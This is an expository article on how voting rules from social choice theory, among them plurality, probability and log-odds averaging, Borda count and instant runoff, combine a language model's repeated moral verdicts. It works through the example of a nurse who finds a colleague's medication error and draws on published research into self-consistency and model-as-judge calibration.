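# Voting rules for combining a language model's sampled moral verdicts

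## Treating sampled verdicts as ballots

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines the field as the study of procedures that turn many individual inputs, such as votes or judgments, into one collective output. Condorcet and Borda pioneered it in eighteenth-century France with juries and elections in mind, but its results are about how inputs are combined, so the inputs need not come from people. They can also come from a large language model. A model asked the same moral question several times may recommend an act in one run and advise against it in the next. Anyone who wants a single verdict then needs a rule for combining the runs, and one way to think about such rules is to treat each run as a ballot.

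A nurse who discovers a colleague's medication error can report it now (R), talk to the colleague first (T) or say nothing (S). Suppose a model answers R in 45 of 100 runs, T in 40 and S in 15. R is the most common answer, but the model gives a different answer in 55 of the runs.

### Why one model gives several answers

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word, a character or a number) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one and adds it to the text. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' moral choices fit any consistent order. They point out that responses to the same prompt vary because of the draw. Before the draw, an identical prompt yields identical probabilities.

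A setting called temperature governs how closely the draw follows those probabilities. At temperature $\tau$, the procedure raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model answers the nurse question with a single letter and gives R, T and S probabilities of 45, 40 and 15%, temperature 1 leaves these unchanged. Temperature 0.5 moves them to about 53, 42 and 6%, and temperature 2 brings them closer together, at about 40, 37 and 23%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing R approaches 100%. For a one-letter answer, a temperature near zero therefore settles the disagreement by a voting rule under which the most probable verdict wins, however probable the others are.

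Most models now write out some reasoning before they answer, so an early sampled token can affect everything after it. A chain that starts from the patient's safety may end at R, while one that starts from fairness to the colleague may end at T. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many chains of reasoning for each problem and kept only the most common final answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, one large model of the time got 56.5% right when it took the most probable token at every step, and 74.4% right with the vote. So taking the most probable token at each step doesn't always lead to the most common answer.

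The probability of an answer is in this case a sum over all the chains that end in it. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) writes it as

$$P_{\theta,\tau}(a \mid x) = \sum_{y:\,A(y)=a} \pi_{\theta,\tau}(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a complete response, $A(y)$ the answer at its end, and $\pi_{\theta,\tau}(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes that response at temperature $\tau$. There are far too many possible responses for anyone to compute this sum directly. Sampling estimates it.

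The prompt also changes verdicts, independently of chance. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts, while repeating an identical prompt changed about 8%. Huang (2026) observes in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that the verdict, the word "yes" and a position on the page all coincide in a yes/no question, so a model biased toward "yes" can approve of an act under one wording and oppose it under another. The order of the options has a separate effect.

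Repeating the same prompt cannot average out any of these effects. If printing R first draws a model toward R, it does so in all hundred runs. An experimenter can either hold the prompt fixed and accept its bias or vary the prompt and pool the answers. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) does both, using questions with a known correct answer. It collects one vote from each of eight presentations of a question and, separately, eight votes from the original presentation. Both designs use eight calls to the model, but they draw votes from different populations.

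### Ballots, profiles and rules

For a fixed model, prompt and temperature, the *verdict distribution* is the set of probabilities with which the model gives each possible verdict. A *sampled verdict* is one draw from that distribution. Nobody observes a reasoning model's verdict distribution directly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva estimated it on a subset of their dilemmas by running each one 15 times and taking the share of runs that ended in each verdict. Fifteen runs are enough to identify a strongly favoured verdict but not to find rare ones reliably, because a verdict with a 5% probability fails to appear in 15 runs almost half the time.

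A *ballot* is what one sample contributes to the vote, a *profile* is the full collection of ballots, and a *voting rule* is a function from profiles to a winning verdict or a ranking of the verdicts. With two options and three samples, there are eight possible profiles. A rule can return either option or a tie for each profile, so there are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible rules. Few of them are sensible. One of them ignores every ballot except the first, which social choice theorists call a dictatorship. Anyone who asks a model once and takes its answer is using this rule.

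For two options there is a well-known way to cut the list down. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority is the only rule that accepts every profile, treats all ballots alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to added support (a tie, for instance, breaks toward an option that gains a vote). So if the nurse could only report or stay silent, and each sample named one of the two, there would be little left to argue about. A third option reopens the question, and much then depends on what the ballots contain. A sample can supply four kinds:

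| Ballot | Last line of the prompt | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict | "What should the nurse do? Answer R, T or S." | R |
| Probabilities | "How likely is each option to be the right one? Give percentages that add up to 100." | R 50, T 40, S 10 |
| A ranking | "Rank R, T and S from best to worst." | R, T, S |
| A pairwise choice | "Which is better, R or T? Answer with one letter." | T |

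Self-consistency uses a single verdict from each run as the ballot. This kind of ballot is the easiest to collect and count, but it discards a lot of information. If a run ends in R, the ballot is the same whether T came out as nearly as good or as indefensible in the reasoning.

Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, make this complaint about majority voting and have the model rank the options instead. Their prompts include worked examples that discuss every option and then rank the options "by likelihood". Likelihood suits their questions, which have correct answers, but in the nurse's case the options need to be ranked from better to worse.

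An experimenter can get probabilities by asking for percentages in the prompt, as in the table, or by reading the model's own token probabilities before drawing any samples. Wasson and colleagues labelled two options 1 and 2, read the probability of each label as the first token of the reply, and rescaled the pair to add up to 1. One reading replaces any number of repeated runs. However, it comes before any reasoning, so they switched reasoning off in all five models they tested. The method also needs a provider that reveals token probabilities, which ruled out Anthropic's Claude. A token probability of 50% for R measures the model's tendency to answer R, whereas a stated 50% is a claim about how likely R is to be right.

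A pairwise ballot gives the model only two options. Wasson and colleagues also used this format, with the instruction "Choose the situation you think is morally worse", and presented every pair in both orders. They had 21 pairs from seven moral principles, whereas the nurse's three options make only three pairs. Each pair has its own prompt, so each run compares only one pair, and the combined answers may not form a consistent ranking.

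Some of these ballots can in principle be derived from others. A ranking of R, T and S includes a verdict (the top option) and three pairwise choices, and a set of unequal probabilities includes a ranking. But each prompt sets a different task, and a model may rank R first more or less often than it answers R when asked for one letter. Even moving the explanation ahead of the verdict changes more than a fifth of verdicts. Experimenters should therefore test whether derived ballots match direct ones before collecting only the most detailed ballot and deriving the rest.

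### How samples differ from voters

The comparison with an election holds mathematically, because theorems about voting rules apply to a profile regardless of where it came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrow's impossibility theorem, the best-known result in the field, also applies to rankings of hypotheses by plausibility and to the several criteria that one person weighs in a decision. Sampled rankings are no more unusual as inputs than these. Counting every ballot equally is even easier to defend here than in politics, because no difference between the samples could justify weighting them differently.

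The reasons for voting do not carry over so well. One standard argument for majority rule is that it leaves the fewest people with a government or a tax they did not want. Samples have no interests, so this argument does not apply to them. A case for counting samples has to rest on what a sample stands for, such as a fallible attempt at the right answer or one moral view among several.

Samples also don't vote strategically. A human voter who expects a favourite to lose may rank a rival lower than they think it deserves. The prompts in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) put a model in that position by giving it a "true" ranking, the other voters' ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. One version then asks for the ballot that secures the best achievable winner. Prompts for ordinary repeated sampling contain none of this. The Borda count, which gives options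 points for their places in each ranking, has long been criticised because voters can manipulate it, but that objection mostly doesn't apply to independent samples. It applies again when several copies of a model debate before they vote, or when the prompt explains how the answers will be combined.

The experimenter also chooses the number of voters and can draw as many samples as the budget allows. Ties are therefore a minor problem, since the experimenter can easily draw more. But in a close case the lead changes as samples come in, and an experimenter who stops when a preferred verdict is ahead has picked the winner. Fixing the number of samples beforehand prevents this.

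Finally, samples under a fixed prompt are independent draws from one distribution, unlike the votes of real people, who read the same newspapers and talk to each other. Separate calls to a model share no memory unless somebody builds one in. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this against a log in which a small open-weight model attempted 500 mathematics problems 256 times each, in each of five sessions. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions, and the correlation due to the session was about 0.0007. The log covers only one small model on mathematics, but sampling works the same way for moral questions. The distribution must stay the same, however, and companies do change the models they host. Huang counts the model version and the date of service as part of what an experiment measures, and pooling answers from March and October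 may combine two different distributions.

This kind of independence is weaker than the kind Condorcet's jury theorem requires. The theorem holds that a majority of independent jurors, each more likely right than wrong, becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. A large majority of samples doesn't give the same assurance, because the samples all come from one model and tend to be wrong on the same problems. In the log that Bay and Yearick analysed, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem, taken over the whole set of problems, was about 0.40, because the model found some problems easy and others hard. The correct answer appeared somewhere among the 256 attempts on 88% of problems, but it was the most common answer on only 45%. Where the correct answer appeared but was not the most common, further sampling makes a wrong answer more certain to win. The nurse's case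 has no answer key, so nobody can check whether the most common verdict is the right one.

### What more samples settle

Let $q$ be the probabilities of the different ballots, $\hat q_n$ their shares among $n$ samples, and $F$ a voting rule that depends only on shares, as plurality, mean probability, the Borda count and pairwise majority all do. By the law of large numbers, $\hat q_n$ approaches $q$ as $n$ grows, so $F(\hat q_n)$ settles on $F(q)$ unless $q$ lies exactly on a tie. For plurality, which picks the verdict with the most samples, Bay and Yearick prove that the winner converges to the model's most common answer.

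How soon this happens depends on the gap between the leading options. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a lower bound on the chance that the most probable of $K$ answers wins a plurality vote among $N$ samples:

$$\Pr(\text{top answer wins}) \ge 1 - \sum_{k=2}^{K} e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k})^2},$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of the top answer and the other $p_k$ those of its rivals. If the model's probabilities for the nurse were 60, 30 and 10%, 60 samples would guarantee the right plurality winner with 95% confidence. At 45, 40 and 15% the same guarantee takes about 2,040. The bound is cautious (a normal approximation suggests about 25 and 900), but the steep rise is real: *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the top two answers,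 so half the gap takes four times the samples. Close moral questions, where people would most want help with the count, are the expensive ones.

Money can buy all of that. It cannot buy the choice of $F$. Suppose the model ranks the nurse's options, and the three rankings it gives have these probabilities:

- R, then T, then S: 45%
- T, then R, then S: 40%
- S, then T, then R: 15%

R wins under plurality rule because it comes first most often. But T ranks above R in 55% of the rankings and above S in 85%, so T beats both in pairwise majority votes. Ten thousand samples would make both results nearly certain, but the two rules would still have different winners.

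Wasson and colleagues list criminal justice, hiring, law, medicine and national security among the fields where language models already serve as decision aids. If a hospital's system acted on the model's judgment in the nurse's case, it would file a report under one rule and wait for a conversation under the other. Whoever wrote the few lines of code that combine the samples would have chosen between the two rules, perhaps without realizing it.

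## Counting verdicts or averaging probabilities

May's theorem settles which rule to use when there are two options and each sample names one. It does not apply to samples that supply probabilities, so different rules can then give different answers even to a yes/no question. Suppose the hospital asks the model whether it would be wrong for the nurse to say nothing. The model writes five chains of reasoning, and the experimenter reads the probability of the answer "wrong" at the end of each. The probabilities are 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.05 and 0.05.

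### Three rules for the same samples

Plurality needs one verdict from each chain. If $a_i$ is the verdict in sample $i$ and there are $n$ samples, the winner is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 if sample $i$ ended in verdict $a$ and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues gave self-consistency this formula in 2022, and the rule is still in everyday use. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes it as common practice for models that grade other models' work, and suggests starting with three to five votes because the gains diminish. If each chain's verdict is its likelier answer, "wrong" wins the nurse example by three votes to two.

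Mean probability averages the readings instead. With $p_i(a)$ for the probability of verdict $a$ in sample $i$, the winner is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(a).$$

The average for "wrong" is 0.35, so the verdict is "not wrong".

A less familiar rule averages log-odds. Odds divide the probability of a verdict by the probability of its opposite, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The logarithm of the odds is zero at a probability of one half, positive above it and negative below, and it has no upper or lower limit. If $p_i$ is the probability of "wrong" in sample $i$, the rule computes

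$$\bar L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and picks "wrong" if $\bar L$ is above zero. The formula $1/(1+e^{-\bar L})$ turns the result back into a probability, which is about 0.26 for the five chains. For three or more options, the equivalent is to multiply each option's probabilities across the samples, take the $n$th root and rescale the results to add up to 1.

Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds agree here, but four chains with readings of 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.01 separate them:

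| Probability of "wrong" after each chain | Majority | Mean probability | Log-odds average, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.05, 0.05 | wrong (3 to 2) | 0.35: not wrong | 0.26: not wrong |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.01 | wrong (3 to 1) | 0.53: wrong | 0.37: not wrong |

The majority depends only on which side of one half each reading falls, so 0.55 and 0.99 count the same. The mean also uses the distance from one half, but it barely changes when a small probability gets smaller. If the fourth reading in the second row were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the mean would fall by about a fifth of a percentage point, while the log-odds result would drop from 0.37 to 0.25. No fourth reading could bring the mean below one half, because the other three add up to 2.1 and so keep it at 0.525 or higher. Under log-odds averaging, a fourth reading below about 0.07 reverses the verdict. A reading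 of exactly zero would determine the verdict by itself, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

*JudgeMoE* (2026), a paper on pooling the scores of several models, calls this a veto, in which one weak judge that puts too little probability on the right answer can override all the others. Whether a veto is a fault depends on why the probability is low. If one chain gives 0.01 because it worked out that the pharmacist had already reported the error, which the other three overlooked, it should override them. But if it gives 0.01 because it misread "say nothing" as "say nothing to the press", its mistake overrides three sound chains. A formula that uses only the probabilities can't distinguish these cases, because the number is 0.01 in both.

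Some methods add log-odds instead of averaging them. The verdict is the same, because dividing by $n$ does not change the sign, but the confidence is much higher. Addition would be correct if each chain provided independent evidence and the starting odds were even. But ten chains from one model are all based on the same short description of the nurse's situation, so adding ten mildly positive log-odds would produce near-certainty without any new facts.

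### When the count and the mean agree

The majorities in the table are based on the assumption that each chain ends in its more likely verdict, so a chain with a reading of 0.55 always ends in "wrong". If the procedure instead draws the final word at temperature 1, that chain ends in "wrong" only 55% of the time. The expected number of "wrong" verdicts in the first example is then 1.75 out of five, and "wrong" has only about a 21% chance of getting a majority.

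With many chains, the share of "wrong" verdicts approaches

$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[p(\text{wrong} \mid r)\big],$$

the average, over all the chains $r$ that the model might write, of the probability of "wrong" after each one. That is also what mean probability estimates. So when the verdicts are temperature-1 draws from the same probabilities that the experimenter would otherwise average, plurality and mean probability have the same winner in the long run. Averaging gets there with fewer samples, because it leaves out the chance in the final draw. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) makes a similar point about yes/no judgments. It adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express "yes", divides by the total for "yes" and "no", and treats the sampled verdict as a one-bit reduction of that number.

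*Best-of-∞* (2025) uses a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the votes so far favour one hypothesis over another, to decide how many samples to draw. Experimenters can do this instead of fixing the number in advance, provided that they set the stopping rule before sampling begins.

In some common set-ups, the count and the mean can disagree however many samples are drawn. A program may sample the reasoning but take the most probable final word, as the table assumed. It may draw the final word at a low temperature, which moves every probability toward 0 or 1. Or the probabilities may be percentages that the model states in its reply, which need not match how often it gives each verdict. In all of these cases, averaging log-odds can also disagree with the count, even with unlimited samples.

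### Evidence from judging text

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much accuracy is lost by taking a model's single verdict and ignoring the probabilities behind it. The models judged the quality of text, not morality. Given a user's request and two replies, they had to pick the reply that people had marked as better. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, all of them well behind current models. It used 2,985 pairs of replies from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and the 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human judges were unanimous.

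Each model judged in three formats: it scored each reply separately, scored both in one prompt, or just named the better one. Scores ran from 1 to 9. The mode is the model's single most probable judgment, while the mean weights every possible judgment by its probability. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, formats and data, with and without written reasoning. When replies were scored separately and without reasoning, using the mean instead of the mode raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0 to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3% for Llama. But when Prometheus named the better MT-Bench reply without reasoning, the mean lowered accuracy from 43.0 to 33.4%.

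When replies were scored separately, most of the mean's gain over the mode came from ties. Suppose the most probable score is 7 for both replies, but one reply also has a 30% chance of an 8 and the other a 30% chance of a 6. The mode ties them at 7, while the means are 7.3 and 6.7. When the models scored without reasoning, the mode tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and on 21% and 45% of MT-Bench pairs. A tie counted as half a point, so the mode scored 50% on the tied RewardBench pairs, while the mean scored 72% for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. On the remaining pairs, the two methods were within 0.2 percentage points.

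This limits what the 92 wins imply for a moral verdict. With one reading and two possible answers, the most probable answer is the one with a probability above one half, so the mode and the mean always agree. They can disagree if the hospital has the model rate each option (reporting, talking to the colleague, or saying nothing) separately from 1 to 9. Two options might then have the same most probable score of 7, but their means would often differ.

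Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried a cautious version of the mean, which subtracts a penalty for the chance of a low score. It was more accurate than the plain mean for GPT-4o (88.4% against 88.0%) and for Llama (79.9% against 79.3%). The differences are small, but the penalty has a use in moral judgment, where two acts may look equally acceptable on average although one carries a real chance of being seriously wrong.

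Written reasoning narrowed the distribution of judgments in every setting measured. When GPT-4o scored replies separately on RewardBench, the standard deviation of its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. When GPT-4o named the better reply instead, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002, so there was almost no variation left to average. Accuracy often fell too. When judgments were combined by their mean, judging without reasoning did better in 30 of 40 comparisons in the two scoring formats. The small models still needed reasoning to name the better reply. Prometheus got 75.4% of MT-Bench pairs right with it and 33.4% without.

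The paper attributes the lost spread to the model committing itself to one line of reasoning, so that the probabilities at the end reflect only that line. Each model in the experiments wrote a single chain, taking the most probable token at every step. The spread that disappears from the last token may reappear as disagreement between chains, but the experiments could not detect this, and the paper lists pooling many chains as unexplored. If so, sampling many chains recovers the lost spread, and counting the verdicts recovers nearly all of it, because when every chain's final probability is close to 0 or 1, the mean probability is almost exactly the share of votes.

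Log-odds averaging behaves worst when all the chains end in near-certainty, because the winning verdict can then depend on how many zeros follow the decimal point. For example, a probability of 0.0001 has a log-odds of about −9.2, which is enough to cancel two probabilities of 0.99.

### How far to trust the probabilities

A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are correct, and likewise for other probabilities. Moral questions have no answer key to check this against, but evidence from other tasks gives some reasons for caution.

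Wang and colleagues tested whether self-consistency improves when likelier chains get more weight. They weighted each vote by the probability of the whole written chain, not the probability of the verdict at its end. On school mathematics problems, weighting by the raw probability cut accuracy from the plain vote's 74.4% to 59.9%. A raw probability shrinks with every token, so it favours short chains. After an adjustment for length, the weights were nearly equal, so the weighted vote got 74.1%. The model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions, and Wang and colleagues concluded that it was not well calibrated. When they also divided each answer's total adjusted weight by its number of votes, which removes the advantage of being popular, accuracy fell to 22.1%, so at least for that model, the useful information was in how many chains agreed.

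A model's preference for round numbers can also distort its probabilities. When Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o score replies from 1 to 99, it gave multiples of five an average probability of 0.036 each, and the numbers next to them only 0.002. Differences in the replies' quality can't plausibly explain that eighteenfold gap. A model that states a percentage in its reply writes the same kind of number, so its stated probabilities may well cluster at round values too. Reading token probabilities directly can miss some of the distribution, because OpenAI's interface revealed only the 20 most likely tokens. On the 99-point scale without reasoning, the scores among those 20 accounted for only about 88 to 90% of the probability.

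Some kinds of miscalibration affect one rule more than another. Suppose the model is uniformly overconfident on the four chains with readings of 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.01, so that the correct log-odds are half as large. Reading the probabilities at temperature 2 makes this correction. The readings become about 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.09, and their mean falls from 0.53 to 0.48, which changes the verdict under mean probability from "wrong" to "not wrong". The verdicts from counting and from log-odds averaging stay the same, because halving every log-odds moves no reading across one half and cannot change the sign of the average. The verdict from log-odds averaging is therefore unaffected by uniform overconfidence but very sensitive to a single extreme reading, and roughly the reverse is true of mean probability.

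A bias toward one answer is worse, since it can make all three rules return the wrong verdict and taking more samples does not remove it. *JudgeMoE* derives a similar lower limit on the error of an average over several judges, because averaging removes only the noise that the judges do not share.

### Pooling before or after the verdict

An experimenter who knows the cause of a bias can arrange for it to cancel out. For presentation order, the usual remedy is to show the model each pair in both orders. The experimenter can then average the two resulting probabilities and take a verdict from the average, or take a verdict from each probability and combine the two verdicts.

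Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 that reporting is better than talking to the colleague when reporting comes first, and 0.4 when it comes second. Converting each probability to a verdict gives one vote for each option, a tie. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.65, so reporting wins. More generally, let $s$ be the log-odds the model would give without any effect of order, and suppose the order adds $b$ in one presentation and subtracts it in the other. The two log-odds are then $s+b$ and $s-b$, and their average is $s$, so the bias cancels exactly. Averaging the probabilities instead picks the same option. The two verdicts, however, split whenever $|b| > |s|$, and the tied vote then doesn't show which option the model favours.

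Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two methods on judgments of text quality and allowed "tie" as an answer. When Llama wrote out its reasoning, combining the most probable verdict from each order gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench and 57.5% on MT-Bench. Pooling the probabilities first raised these to 73.1% and 78.1%. GPT-4o was far less sensitive to order, and pooling raised its RewardBench accuracy by only 0.3 points with reasoning (88.1% to 88.4%) and 1.0 point without (89.3% to 90.3%).

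Pooling first picks a winner even when the two orders conflict, and some of those winners are wrong. On RewardBench, it raised Llama's mean squared error, which penalises confident mistakes more than ties, from 0.240 to 0.265. Reporting the mean as a degree of preference, without rounding it to a winner, lowered the error to between 0.207 and 0.222. A hospital could use the unrounded mean to decide whether to consult an ethics committee, but it needs a winner when it has to act.

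To average probabilities, the experimenter has to read them at the token where the model settles on its verdict. This was easy in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), because the verdict was the first token in 99.7% of one judge's replies and in all of the other's. The study compared a method that averages probabilities over both presentation orders, using two calls per verdict, with one that counts four sampled verdicts per judge. When a model reasons at length first, it may in effect make its choice many sentences before the verdict appears, and the probabilities may end up near 0 or 1 in both orders. Averaging them then gives the same split as counting the two verdicts.

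### Averaging over wordings of a moral question

The same method works for wordings. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, applied it to 28 language models of the time. Their survey had 1,367 scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687 of them one action was clearly better, as in whether to stop for a pedestrian. In the other 680 neither was, as in whether to tell a white lie. Each scenario came in six question forms: three wordings, each with the actions in both orders. The researchers drew ten answers per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones, at temperature 1, and estimated the probability of action $a$ as

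$$\hat p(a) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}(a_{z,i} = a),$$

where $Z$ is the set of question forms, $M$ the number of answers per form and $a_{z,i}$ the action in answer $i$ to form $z$.

This is the mean of the forms' vote shares. If all the answers to an ambiguous scenario are valid, it equals the share of all 60 votes, so the action with the higher mean is also the plurality winner. This equality does not hold when some answers are invalid. The researchers left invalid answers out and set the probability to 0.5 for any form with no valid answers. A form with two valid answers has the same weight as a form with ten, so each of its answers counts five times as much.

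Taking a majority within each form and then counting the forms would be a different rule. If an action gets six of ten answers under four of the forms and none under the other two, its mean is 0.4, but it wins four forms to two. The two rules disagree here as they did on the nurse's five chains, with wordings in place of chains.

Weighting the forms equally is also a choice. Scherrer and colleagues write $p(z)$ for the weight of each form and let the analyst choose the weights, since nobody knows how often real users would phrase a question in each way. They warn that different weights can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In the example, doubling the weight of the four favourable forms would raise the mean from 0.40 to 0.48, and tripling it would raise the mean to 0.51 and reverse the verdict.

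A model's mean may be near one half because the model is undecided under every question form, or because it gives firm answers that change with the form. To separate these cases, the researchers also measured the average uncertainty within each form and the consistency between forms. Several small models had uncertain means even on the clear scenarios. OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 mostly gave firm answers that depended on the form, whereas Google's flan-t5-small and two small BigScience models were consistently unsure. For the nurse, a mean of 0.5 might reflect a hard question if the model is consistently undecided, but it reflects the prompts more if the model's answers change with the form.

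Most of the 28 models favoured the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, had definite preferences even in the ambiguous scenarios, with average splits of about 80 to 20.

### Weighting by reliability

All the averages so far give every reading or every wording the same weight. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, estimated weights from the data instead. They pooled scores from four different models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-13B), not repeated samples of one. Each model read 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and scored from 0 to 1 how acceptable the behaviour was under justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and commonsense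 morality.

The method assumes that each behaviour is either acceptable or not under a given theory, and that each model's scores follow one bell curve for acceptable behaviour and another for unacceptable behaviour, both cut off at 0 and 1. Nobody supplies the right answers. The algorithm starts from a guess about the curves and computes the probability that each behaviour is acceptable. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the curves and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. With even starting odds, the pooled probability $\gamma$ satisfies

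$$\log\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = \sum_m \log\frac{f_m(a_m \mid \text{acceptable})}{f_m(a_m \mid \text{not acceptable})},$$

where $a_m$ is model $m$'s score and $f_m$ the height of its curve at that score. This is addition of log-odds, but with each model's score translated first. GPT-3.5's curves centre on 0.55 for acceptable and 0.27 for unacceptable behaviour, and GPT-4o mini's on 0.66 and 0.42. A score of 0.5 from GPT-3.5 therefore favours "acceptable" by about 2.7 to 1, while the same score from GPT-4o mini favours "not acceptable" by about 1.6 to 1. A plain average would treat both scores as neutral.

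To test robustness, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that gave 0 or 1 at random. Under plain averaging, on all five theories, the fake model agreed with the pooled verdict better than any real model did, with F1 scores (a measure of agreement with a maximum of 100) between 72 and 81. This is because the four real models' scores average only about 0.58 on behaviour that the weighted pool judged acceptable, so a single random 0 pulls the five-way mean down to 0.46, below the threshold. Under the weighted method, the fake model's F1 scores fell to between 42 and 56, and the real models' changed by less than a tenth of a point. Plain averaging is vulnerable to an extreme voter when everyone else stays near the middle, even though no voter has a veto.

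The test shows that the method can ignore noise, but not that the pooled verdicts are right. The authors do not claim that they are. They describe their aim as coherence, because social dilemmas seldom have an objectively correct answer. Reliability here means fitting the pattern of the other models' scores, so a model that was alone in noticing a real wrong would lose influence, as would one that answered at random. On 400 cases rated by people, the pooled verdict matched the human one 56% of the time for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism. These figures rose to 68% and 78% where the people had chosen "totally moral" or "totally immoral".

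Weights can also come from a test with known answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) weights each judge's vote by $\log\frac{c+1}{n-c+1}$, where $c$ is the number of test questions the judge got right out of $n$. A judge with 80 of 100 right gets a weight of about 1.35, and one with 1 of 2 right gets zero. Repeated samples of one model all share that model's track record, so they get the same weight, and if that weight is positive, the weighted vote gives the same result as plurality.

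Question forms do have track records, because an experimenter can use the same six for every dilemma. The experimenter could then treat each form as a judge and estimate its reliability by either method. Without an answer key, however, a form's weight would depend on how often it agreed with the others, so a bias shared by most of the forms would be mistaken for reliability.

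## Asking each sample for a ranking

A hospital that wants more than one verdict from each run can ask the model to put the nurse's options in order. Suppose 100 samples rank reporting the error now (R), talking to the colleague first (T) and saying nothing (S) as follows:

- R, then T, then S: 40 samples
- S, then T, then R: 35 samples
- T, then R, then S: 25 samples

If each sample had named only its first choice, the count would be 40 for R, 35 for S and 25 for T, and it would not show that T never comes last. *Compare to Correct* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a count can leave out, using two sets of seven rankings with the same first choices: three for A, two for B and two for C. The lower places differ, so B beats both rivals in pairwise majority votes in one set, and A does in the other. The paper's method estimates the missing order from the model's confidence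 in each answer, without changing the prompt, but asking for the order is more direct.

### Three ways to count rankings

The Borda count gives an option one point for every option below it. With $m$ options, first place earns $m-1$ points and last place earns none. If $r_i(a)$ is the position of option $a$ in ranking $i$, its total over $n$ samples is

$$B(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(m - r_i(a)\big).$$

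R gets two points from each of 40 samples and one from each of 25, which makes 105. S gets 70, all from the 35 samples that put it first. T gets two points from each of 25 samples and one from each of the other 75, so it wins with 125.

Instant-runoff voting starts by counting first choices. If no option has more than half, the option with the fewest drops out, and each ranking that had it on top now counts for its next remaining option. This repeats until one option has a majority. Here T drops out with 25 first choices. Those 25 samples all rank R second, so R beats S by 65 to 35.

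Mean reciprocal rank voting uses a measure that was designed for search engines. An option scores 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, and the option with the highest average wins:

$$M(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{r_i(a)}.$$

R's average is $(40 + 25/2 + 35/3)/100 \approx 0.642$, and T's is $(25 + 75/2)/100 = 0.625$, so R wins narrowly.

| Rule | R | T | S | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
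| Plurality | 40 | 25 | 35 | R |
| Instant runoff, last round | 65 | out | 35 | R |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.567 | R |
| Borda count | 105 | 125 | 70 | T |

### What a second place is worth

T has the fewest first places and by far the most second places, so whether it wins depends on how much a second place is worth. If a first place scores 1, a second place $w$ and a last place 0, R scores $40 + 25w$ and T scores $25 + 75w$, so T wins if $w$ is above 0.3. Plurality sets $w$ at 0 and the Borda count sets it at 0.5. The reciprocal-rank scores of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 become 1, 0.25 and 0 on this scale, which makes $w$ slightly too low for T to win. If each sample instead approved of its top two options equally, $w$ would be 1 and T would win by 100 to 65.

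Instant runoff has no fixed $w$. It counts a sample's second choice only after the first choice has dropped out, and T drops out before any of its 75 second places count. A compromise option therefore needs enough first places to survive the early rounds.

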